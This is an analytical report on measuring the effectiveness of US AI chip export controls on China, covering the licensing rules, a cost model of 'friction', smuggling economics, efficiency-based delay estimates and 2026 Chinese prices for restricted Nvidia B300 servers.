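# Measuring whether AI chip export controls work: costs, diversion and access

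## What the chip controls restrict, and what counts as success

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which artificial intelligence (AI) chips companies may sell to China. Chinese developers still get many AI chips by buying them legally, buying them from smugglers or renting them in data centres abroad. They often pay more or wait longer than an American company would, and sometimes risk losing the supply altogether. Friction is the extra money, time and risk that a restriction adds to getting usable computing power, or "compute". An analyst who measures friction can judge the controls very differently from one who asks only whether chips got through.

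### Why developers need so many chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text, images or code through it and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips can do many of these calculations at once. Even so, one chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them and split the work. They also need chips to run the finished model, because every answer to a user takes more arithmetic. At the end of 2025, xAI, a leading American developer, held chips of all types with roughly the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

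The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter of a controlled chip must apply to BIS for a licence. In 2022, BIS began applying a "presumption of denial" to applications for China, meaning it refuses unless the applicant can show good reason. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, BIS also controls certain chips made abroad if the maker relied on particular American technology, software or equipment. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips.

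To decide which chips are too powerful, BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 has a peak of about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same.

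As of February 2025, BIS placed a data-centre chip in its strictest category if its TPP was 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualified if its "performance density", roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or higher. The density limit is meant to stop manufacturers from splitting one powerful design into several small chips that each fall below the TPP threshold. Another category covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

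### The rules, and how often they changed

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first rule, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. The rule restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. The research centre CSET explains that Nvidia designed versions for China to stay below that limit. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the data-exchange limit with the density limit. From November 2023 it also required licences for Chinese-headquartered companies buying outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement.

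Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip weak enough to sell to China without a licence. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for that chip too. The US government reversed course in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

That last development makes the effect of the controls harder to measure. A Chinese company that wanted H20s in the autumn of 2025 and had none may have been short of them because of its own government, which wants developers to use domestic chips. An analyst who attributes every missing chip to American policy would be counting some shortages that Beijing caused.

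On 13 January 2026 BIS loosened the rules again. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, provided that their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An exporter may send China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and bringing them into the United States for testing exposes them to a 25 percent tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites reports that China was approving imports selectively and sometimes only if the buyer also bought domestic chips.

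The latest change restricts chips that never enter China. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s by the arithmetic above.

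### Three tests of success

The US government has never settled on one aim. When it introduced the first rule, the Biden administration wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, according to GAO's summary of a speech by the National Security Advisor. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the blunter goal of impairing Chinese AI by cutting off access to high-end chips. By January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was defending H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Tang and Tran ask whether the aim is to cap Chinese capability, to slow it or merely to shape the conditions in which it develops.

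Most arguments about whether the controls "work" turn on which of three tests the speaker has in mind:

- No access: do Chinese developers go without the restricted chips?
- Less or dearer access: do they get less compute for their money, or get it later or at greater risk, than they would have without the controls?
- A slower rival: is Chinese AI further behind than it would otherwise have been?

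Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese company has $250 million to spend on H100s. Without controls, it would pay $25,000 a chip and have 10,000 within three months. With controls, it finds a broker who charges $50,000 a chip and takes nine months, so it gets 5,000. The policy fails the no-access test because 5,000 banned chips are running in China. It does fairly well on the dearer-access test because the company has half the compute it would have had, and gets it six months later.

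The rival may or may not be slower. The company's engineers may find a way to train the same model on 5,000 chips. Or a local government may provide another $250 million, so the company gets its full 10,000 chips, although somebody in China has still paid twice the price for them. An analyst can observe a price or a delay but can only estimate the effect on a rival's progress, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

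The tests can also disagree in the other direction. If the company imports nothing but rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia at the price an American customer would pay, the controls have imposed no friction on it. An official who counts only shipments into China would still judge the controls a complete success.

CSIS mostly applies the no-access test. It argues that controls cannot stop every sale because chips are small and factories make them by the millions. This is true, but it would be true of almost any ban on small, valuable goods. CSIS also reports that the early controls caused price spikes for some types of device, which is evidence of friction. Its stronger objection, which concerns the slower-rival test, is that expensive foreign chips give Chinese companies and the state a reason to build their own. If so, a control could raise costs for years and still leave the rival better supplied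 in the end. The no-access test seems the least useful of the three for judging controls that don't stop every sale, because they fail it whether a few chips get through or many.

### Four routes, and a unit for adding them up

Chinese developers obtain compute in four ways. They import chips legally, as they did with the H20. They buy chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei. They buy smuggled chips diverted from a permitted buyer or country. Or they rent chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet.

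The boundaries between the listed categories are not always clear. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to produce 2 million components for its Ascend AI processors. A tally of China's domestic production that includes those processors therefore counts foreign manufacturing that Huawei got by deception.

Developers can also switch between routes. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on renting would push some companies back towards buying hardware, including from smugglers, while plentiful H200s would reduce demand for rented chips. Epoch AI saw a hint of this in 2025, when the end of the American H20 restriction appeared, at first, to reduce demand in the grey market, the trade inside China in controlled chips. The friction a developer faces depends on the best option still open, so a high price on one route is little evidence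 of that friction by itself. For example, a developer facing a smuggler who charges double will rent instead if renting is cheaper.

Adding the routes together requires a common unit, because a thousand old chips provide much less compute than a thousand new ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which compares chips by their peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip with half the H100's peak counts as 0.5 H100e. Epoch AI uses this unit for legal imports, domestic production and smuggling. Its smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, because those chips never cross the border.

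The H100e unit measures a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory speed. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, whose peak arithmetic speed matches the H100's, so an H20 counts as roughly a sixth of an H100e. That is reasonable for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. But when a chip runs a finished model, it has to read the model's numbers from memory to produce each new word or fragment of a word. It does comparatively little arithmetic with each number, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed far more than its memory speed, so the chip can serve users much better than the one-sixth figure suggests.

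Chinese buyers seem to have valued the H20 at more than a sixth of an H100. Epoch AI converts the almost $18 billion of H20 imports into about 220,000 H100e, or about $80,000 per H100e. One of its smuggling cases lists 5,600 actual H100s with a manufacturer's value of $140 million, or $25,000 each. Part of that gap must reflect scarcity, because Chinese customers could not legally buy the H100, but it is hard to believe that scarcity explains all of it.

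TPP has the same limitation, because it also measures peak arithmetic. The memory limit in BIS's January 2026 rule partly fixes this. Neither score accounts for software, the links between chips or how much of the peak a developer manages to use. Both also count a smuggled server in full even if it breaks down and has no warranty.

### What officials count

No official body appears to publish a measure of friction. BIS mostly publishes records of its own activity. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before, as well as 162 indictments, 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments in 73 countries, and an average of 62 days to process a licence application. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), testimony to a House committee in July, uses the same penalty totals as evidence of success and asks Congress to raise the enforcement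 budget from $122 million to $301 million.

Penalties are a poor guide to what Chinese developers pay. They rise when enforcement improves, but they can also rise when there is more smuggling to punish. They also don't mainly concern AI chips. One case over chip-design software accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties BIS imposed in 2025.

BIS also told Congress that in fiscal 2025 the controls had ensured that sensitive goods "were not diverted to parties of concern". This amounts to claiming that the controls passed the no-access test, which is hard to reconcile with a criminal case that BIS describes a few pages later. In that case, prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to unlawfully export $2.5 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI reads the indictment as alleging that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025, during that fiscal year.

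BIS has a framework for judging its controls. Coyne's *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, an undated set of slides with data up to January 2025, lists the questions that BIS's Office of Technology Evaluation asks after a control takes effect. The office asks whether the control ended legal trade with the restricted country, and to what extent it limited shipments through third countries and smuggling. The questions don't cover what the remaining trade costs the buyer. BIS may know more than it publishes, since its sources, according to Coyne, include licensing files, shipment records and compulsory industry surveys.

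There has been little assessment of effectiveness outside BIS either. Senators Romney and Hassan (2024) asked GAO in January 2024 to assess how effective the controls were. The report that GAO sent them and another senator that December covers how BIS wrote the rules and how companies comply, but GAO says in it that it "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives". The Commerce Department's inspector general has looked at procedure. Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS checked shipments to China and Hong Kong on time and pursued likely violators. In another audit, Commerce OIG found weaknesses in how BIS selects high-risk shipments to check, which makes even the tally of 1,840 checks hard to interpret.

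In April 2026, Representative Greg Stanton introduced a bill that would require the State Department to publish, within 360 days, a quantitative assessment of how the semiconductor controls have affected China's military, industry and AI, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026). The site lists no progress on the bill since the day he introduced it.

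## A cost model: how friction becomes a number

Supporters of the controls often claim that they raise Chinese costs but seldom say by how much. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes an analyst who insists that, even with today's smuggling, the controls "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development". Checking that claim requires combining the effects of high prices, broken servers and cancelled rentals into a single figure, such as the friction multiplier. This is the average cost of a unit of usable compute for a restricted developer divided by the cost for an unrestricted one. A multiplier of 1 means the controls add no cost, while a multiplier of 2 means a restricted developer gets half as much usable compute per dollar.

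### The cost of one usable unit

The calculation starts with a single route, such as buying smuggled servers:

cost per usable unit = (purchase price + running cost) ÷ (lifetime compute × utilisation × chance of staying usable)

Running cost covers electricity, data-centre space and staff. Lifetime compute is the amount of computation the chips could do if they ran at full speed until their owner retired them. Utilisation is the share of that total the developer gets, which is well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The last term allows for the chance that police seize the chips, that the chips break and nobody will repair them, or that a data centre cancels a rental.

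This example uses invented figures for an eight-chip server. An American company pays $300,000 for the server and another $200,000 to run it for four years, which gives it about 280,000 chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is equivalent to 112,000 chip-hours at full speed, at a cost of roughly $4.50 each. A Chinese company pays a smuggler $1.5 million for the same server, five times as much, and the same $200,000 to run it. It expects to lose 15 percent of the server's working life to faults and other trouble, so it gets about 95,000 full-speed chip-hours at about $18 each.

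The Chinese company's total cost is therefore four times the American company's, although its server was five times as expensive. The higher server price doesn't raise the cost of electricity, so on its own it would have made the total only 3.4 times as high. The server's lost working life raises that to four times.

The chance that a chip stays usable is harder to estimate than its price. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a rough figure for breakdowns. Nvidia's specification for the A100, the H100's predecessor, implies that fewer than 1 percent of the chips fail each year. A study of a large supercomputer found that an older Nvidia chip failed about five times as fast as its specification implied, so CNAS multiplied the A100's rate by five and got about 5 percent. At that rate,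 an owner who can't get replacements would have about 90 percent of the chips working, on average, over four years, which adds about 11 percent to the cost of each usable hour. The chips in that supercomputer failed at a rate of 28 percent a year, so the 5 percent figure could be far off for a newer chip.

The last term should include only chips that the authorities take from the developer. When customs officers stop a shipment, the smuggler normally bears the loss and has already allowed for it in the price, so adding it here would count it twice. Once the chips are inside China, the developer's risk of losing them to seizure is probably small, because Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade.

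Rentals need different treatment again, because a developer stops paying when the data centre cancels its contract. The developer loses the weeks it takes to move its work elsewhere, but it doesn't lose the rent for the remaining years unless it paid in advance.

The cost of a usable Chinese-made chip depends partly on how many chips fail at the factory. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* gives an estimate that the most advanced process at SMIC, the Chinese chip manufacturer, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent. It also reports that SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's. If the cost estimate is per wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips, a working SMIC chip costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much to make as TSMC's. If the estimate already accounts for failed chips, it costs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much. Neither range measures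 the difference in what a developer pays, because manufacturing is only part of a chip's price and the Chinese state may subsidise the rest.

### Combining the routes

To get the multiplier, an analyst divides each route's cost by the unrestricted cost, weights the result by the route's share of all the usable compute, and adds up. Suppose a developer gets a third of its compute from smuggled chips at 1.8 times the normal cost, a third from domestic chips at 1.5 times and a third from rented chips at 1.1 times. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic:

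(1.8 + 1.5 + 1.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.47

The shares have to be shares of compute. If the developer instead spends a third of its money on each route, it gets more compute from the cheap one, and the multiplier falls to about 1.41. This mistake is easy to make because estimates of China's real shares vary a lot, and some sources report dollars while others report chips.

The same weighting further reduces the effect of the fivefold server price. If a developer gets a quarter of its compute from those servers, at four times the normal cost, and the rest at 1.2 times, its multiplier is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.9. So a report that servers sell at five times the American price can be accurate even if the developer's total compute costs have not quite doubled.

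An average also understates the cost of expanding. If this developer has used up the cheaper options, its next unit of compute costs four times the normal amount, and it will consider that cost when deciding whether to attempt a larger training run. The price of a smuggled server is therefore fairly good evidence of friction for the buyers who are shortest of chips.

### Enforcement as a tax

The best-developed theory of why smuggled goods cost more comes from research on illegal drugs. In a 1986 essay, "Risks and Prices", Reuter and Kleiman argued that dealers, who are in business to make money, pass the costs of enforcement on to users. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, restate the idea by comparing enforcement to a tax. If police consistently seize a third of all drugs, dealers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and the price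 covers the extra half kilogram. The 1.5 comes from dividing one kilogram by the two-thirds share that gets through, which is the same arithmetic as dividing by the chance of staying usable.

Dealers also charge for the risks they take. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of the price of cocaine in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia accounted for 1 percent of the price. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent, compensation for physical risk 33 percent, and seizures of drugs and assets 8 to 11 percent.

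Unlike drugs, chips have a manufacturer's price that is a large part of what the final buyer pays. It is half if a smuggled chip costs twice the American price. It therefore matters a good deal whether middlemen add a fixed sum or a percentage. Caulkins and Reuter illustrate this with heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. If the border price rises by half and each dealer passes on only the extra dollars, the street price rises by about 5 percent. If dealers' costs depend on the value of what they handle, for instance because of theft, the street price also rises by half. Caulkins and Reuter consider it an open question which of these happens. For servers, a percentage seems more natural, since a broker's main costs are probably the money tied up in the goods and the risk of losing them.

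In *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Grunewald and Aird (2023) tried to calculate this tax by adding up smugglers' expenses. They imagined two schemes in 2025. In the first, many shell companies in several countries buy small batches from distributors. Wages, offices and shipping come to about $4,700 a chip, which adds 47 percent to the price of a $10,000 A100 and 14 percent to that of a $35,000 H100. In the second, a few front companies run small but real cloud services, order thousands of chips at a time from Nvidia or server makers, and send most of them to China. This adds $580 a chip, or 5.7 percent for an A100 and 1.6 percent for an H100. The second scheme is cheaper per chip mainly because it moves more chips, about 14,000 a year compared with 1,500.

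Grunewald and Aird concluded that costs this low would probably neither discourage smuggling nor determine a country's AI capabilities. But they acknowledge that most of the inputs are intuitions, and the 95 percent range for an A100 in the first scheme runs from 0.9 to 3,900 percent. They also assumed that smugglers charge just enough to break even. The payroll is based on what software engineers earn in Vietnam and includes nothing for the risk of prison, which Reuter and Kleiman considered central. The $580 also seems to leave out lost chips. Grunewald and Aird assume that about 2 percent go missing on the way, and 2 percent of a $35,000 H100 is $700, which is more than the entire estimate. Their figures are best read as the minimum a smuggler must charge. Anything buyers pay above that is compensation for risk or profit from scarcity, and the price alone isn't enough to tell how much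 is each.

More punishment does not necessarily mean more friction, as the history of drug enforcement suggests. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Over the same period, the price of cocaine fell by three quarters. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research and found that prohibition itself keeps prices far above legal levels, but they found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. By analogy, the first chip controls may have added most of the friction, and the recent jump in BIS penalties may have added little.

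The analogy with drugs has limits. Caulkins and Reuter point out that when one country cuts drug production, farmers elsewhere take it up, but nobody can take up production of H100s that way. Grunewald and Aird consider procurement the weakest point of a large smuggling operation because so few companies make the chips. Enforcement aimed at those companies' sales might therefore achieve more than the record of drug enforcement suggests.

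### Surcharges, caps and buyers who find nothing

A surcharge raises the price and lets buyers decide how many chips to buy, while a cap fixes the number of chips, so the price rises until demand matches it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Chinese companies would buy 100,000 chips a year at the American price of $25,000, and 2,000 fewer for every $1,000 added to the price. Later their demand grows to 150,000 chips a year at the same price.

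| Policy | Original demand | After demand grows |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent surcharge | 87,500 chips at $31,250 | 137,500 chips at $31,250 |
| Cap of 50,000 chips | 50,000 chips at $50,000 | 50,000 chips at $75,000 |

Economists call the surcharge that would reduce purchases as much as a cap does the cap's tariff equivalent. In this example it is 100 percent at first and 200 percent after demand grows, although the government hasn't touched the cap. If demand responds to price by a constant percentage, there is a simple formula:

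tariff equivalent = (uncapped quantity ÷ capped quantity)^(1/ε) − 1

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. A cap that halves purchases has a tariff equivalent of 41 percent if ε is 2, 100 percent if it is 1, and 300 percent if it is 0.5. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of ε for AI chips in China, so even an analyst who knows exactly how many chips the controls kept out can't say how much those chips were worth to the buyers.

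The two policies also send the money to different people. A surcharge goes to the government. Under the original cap, whoever manages to import the 50,000 chips gains the $25,000 price gap on each one, a total of $1.25 billion a year, and that gap also attracts smugglers.

BIS's January 2026 policy on the H200 combines a cap with a 25 percent charge. Hwang (2026), in *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, prefers this to a ban but objects that 25 percent barely reduces the reward for smuggling when Chinese demand supports a premium of several hundred percent. Hwang gives no source for that premium, and the objection holds only when Chinese companies want more H200s than the cap allows. Scarcity then sets the price, and the charge mostly moves part of the importers' gain to the US Treasury. If Chinese companies could import all the H200s they wanted at 25 percent above the American price,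 few would pay a smuggler more than that.

The cost model assumes that anyone willing to pay the going price can find a seller. Caulkins and Reuter explain what happens when buyers can't by comparing two oil crises. In July 2008 oil reached $147 a barrel, but drivers could always buy petrol if they paid enough. During the 1973 embargo some filling stations had none. An analyst who looked only at prices in 1973 would have missed the drivers who couldn't buy petrol.

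The same can happen with chips. Imagine that ten Chinese laboratories want H100s. Four know a smuggler and pay double, and six find no supplier they trust. The recorded price premium, the price in China divided by the American price, is 2. It leaves out the other six, who have no price to record and whose real burden is whatever they lose by using weaker chips or giving up the project. Or suppose a licensed importer sells every chip at the American price and chooses its customers by connections. The price premium is then 1, which looks like no friction, even though half the buyers may get nothing. Waiting times and unfilled orders can reveal such shortages when prices don't. Grunewald and Aird cite a 2023 report that some orders for Nvidia chips in China would take over half a year to arrive.

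### Scarcer supply or stronger demand

A price can rise because there are fewer chips or because more people want them. The same 2023 report by Grunewald and Aird cites one press report of the banned A100 selling in China for $19,150, against a normal price of about $10,000, and another of the A800 selling for $36,500, against about $15,000. The A800 was a version of the A100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could then still sell to China. So the legal chip sold for about 2.4 times its normal price, compared with about 1.9 times for the banned one.

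Smuggling costs can't explain the A800's premium. Grunewald and Aird attribute it to a shortage of GPUs, and warn that the shortage probably affected the 2023 prices of banned chips far more than smuggling costs did. Even so, the controls may have caused some of the premium, because companies that could no longer buy H100s had to queue for permitted chips instead, which increased demand for them.

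Sales quantities help show whether a price rose because supply shrank or because demand grew. If the price rises and sales fall, supply must have shrunk, and if both rise, demand must have grown. In either case, the other factor may also have changed by a smaller amount, and for smuggled chips the quantity is usually less certain than the price. Dividing the Chinese price by the American price in the same month removes the effect of a worldwide shortage, but not the effect of a surge in demand in China alone.

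Whether such a surge should count depends on what the measure is for. Unlike a Chinese company facing a fixed cap, an American company whose business takes off can buy more chips at roughly the old price. The extra cost is therefore friction caused by the controls, but it isn't evidence that BIS has become better at catching smugglers.

### From cost to delay

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. A company with half as much compute as its rival can therefore wait until the job needs only half as much. If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the wait in years is:

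delay = ln(friction multiplier) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate of about 6 for the yearly gain. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. To measure how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe was the same and only the amount of compute differed. They then attributed the improvement in leading models that extra compute didn't explain to better methods. With a gain of 6, a doubling of cost is equivalent to a delay of ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months. A fivefold cost is equivalent to about 11 months, and the multiplier of 1.47 from the earlier example is equivalent to 2.6 months.

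These delays are sensitive to the efficiency estimate, for which Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. At 1, the methods never improve and the company never catches up. Much of the spread comes from the Llama 3.1 family, which on its own implies a gain of about 20. They say they are suspicious of that result but have no strong reason to drop it. An older, widely used estimate is 3. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16 to 60, based on how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones.

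| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay at a multiplier of 1.47 | at 2 | at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 months | 7.6 months | 17.6 months |
| 6 | 2.6 months | 4.6 months | 10.8 months |
| 16 | 1.7 months | 3.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 60 | 1.1 months | 2.0 months | 4.7 months |

MIRI's question is closer to the situation of a Chinese developer trying to match an existing American model. However, a reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that a few models drive the result, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor efficiency with a great deal of compute. If a later model matches one of these with much less compute, part of the gain comes from avoiding the first developer's waste. A follower benefits either way, but can't expect every model it tries to match to have been trained so inefficiently.

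The formula also treats both companies' compute as fixed, when in reality it grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year. If both companies expand at that pace and the restricted one always has half as much, then better methods and more chips together are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 25 a year, and the delay shrinks from 4.6 months to 2.6. But if a cap freezes the restricted company's compute while its rival keeps expanding, the delay starts at 4.6 months and lengthens by more than nine months every year. So a multiplier of 2 can represent a modest lag or a rapidly widening one, depending on whether the control works more like a surcharge or a cap.

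The formula also assumes that a new method helps small and large developers equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of language model, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which is the basis of most current systems. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The benefit of switching therefore grew with scale, and they infer that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute, which would make the delay longer than the formula suggests. However, their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and Chinese developers adopted the Transformer long ago. The later improvements they tested gave about the same benefit at every size, so the correction is probably small for two companies whose compute differs by a factor of two.

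It is less clear whether a company with fewer chips also discovers new methods more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast with a model in which investment in compute feeds progress in algorithms. If that is right, friction both reduces a company's compute and slows its algorithmic progress. For example, if the restricted company starts with half its rival's compute and improves its methods fivefold a year while the rival achieves a sixfold improvement, the delay begins at 5.2 months and grows by about 1.4 months a year.

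*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. It lists 36 methods used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. About half would still have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. The estimates omit failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies kept secret, and they count minor and major improvements equally. Still, eight H100s is very few, and a Chinese developer can copy a published method without repeating the research. It seems reasonable to assume the same efficiency gain for both sides when methods are public, and a Chinese disadvantage when they are secret.

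Converting extra cost into delay works only if the company can't raise more money to cover the higher prices. The cost and the delay calculated from it measure the same burden, so an analyst who reports that the controls doubled costs and also set the company back 4.6 months has counted it twice.

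## Prices paid in China for restricted servers and rented chips

The cost model uses purchase prices and rents, and Chinese traders have quoted both to journalists. The most complete price series is for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to China. The B300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025.

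### The B300 server, from late 2025 to November 2026

Nvidia's B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States in late 2025, according to the Reuters report *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). By the end of April 2026, the price had risen to 7 million yuan (about $1 million) in China and $550,000 in the United States. Around the middle of the year, the Financial Times reported a Chinese price of more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* retells that report and puts the American retail price near $400,000.

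On 3 August, the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reported in *B300半年涨三倍* that quotes were above 12 million yuan and that sellers were now changing prices daily instead of weekly. The business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), in *倒卖B300* (2026), reported prices of more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October, compared with about $550,000 at the factory in the United States.

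Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a server price of $2.8 million in early November. Later that month, the Washington Post found sellers asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server that costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, puts the Chinese price at five to six times the American price.

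The last column of the table below shows every premium recalculated using the same American price, $550,000. The dollar figures for August to October assume 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate Caijing's conversions imply.

| Date | Price in China | American price | Price premium | Premium at $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
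| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Early August | over 12 million yuan ($1.8 million) | – | – | 3.3 |
| September | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $550,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 October | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Early November | $2.8 million | – | – | 5.1 |
| Late November | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5.0 to 6.8 | 5.5 to 6.2 |

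The choice of American price matters most in the mid-2026 row, where the same Chinese price gives a premium of 2.8 or 2.0. The sources' prices may be for different machines. The Financial Times figure is for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server, while other manufacturers sell theirs with different amounts of memory and networking equipment. A contract that Caijing saw specifies a "3T" model, which probably means three terabytes of main memory, an expensive amount during a memory shortage.

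Tax also affects the comparison. The price in that contract includes tax, and China charges 13 percent value-added tax on ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong. If the October quote of 17 million yuan included it too, the premium without tax was about 4.1 rather than 4.6. Accounting for warranties would raise the premium, because an American buyer can get repairs from Nvidia and a Chinese buyer of a diverted server can't.

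None of this changes the overall trend much. The Chinese price rose more than fivefold in a year, while the American price rose by 20 percent at most.

It is less clear whether the premium in late 2025 was unusually low. In July 2025, according to DIGITIMES, servers with eight B200s, a slightly older Blackwell chip, sold in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, a 50 percent premium. That implies a normal price of roughly $280,000 to $330,000, far below the $500,000 that Reuters' sources gave for a B300 server a few months later. The apparent fall in the premium from 50 percent to 20 percent may therefore reflect cheaper smuggling, or just different estimates of the normal price.

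### Servers now and servers later

Most of these figures are spot prices, for servers that sellers claim to have in stock. Buyers who can wait pay much less. An employee of a company that buys servers for Chinese customers told Caijing that in early August a B300 server cost $1.35 million for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks. By 8 September the company had a contract at 10.3 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for delivery in 4 to 8 weeks. Servers in stock cost more than 15 million yuan that month. Waiting a month or two therefore cut the price by almost a third and lowered the premium from 4.1 to 2.8.

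Buyers who take the discount risk never receiving the server. Under the September contract, a seller who delivers late owes the buyer 5 percent of the price. A seller who sells the server to somebody else owes 30 percent, plus a refund with interest. Ignoring the interest, a seller gains by breaking the contract once the spot price exceeds 13.4 million yuan. At 15 million, the gain is about 1.6 million yuan. Zhou Zijie, a broker whom Caijing followed, believes that the servers in stock in Shenzhen had all come from broken contracts of this kind.

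If the seller paid the 30 percent penalty, the buyer could put it towards a server at the spot price and spend only about 11.9 million yuan. But Caijing warns that the law is unlikely to protect a contract for illicitly sourced goods, so the buyer can't count on receiving the penalty.

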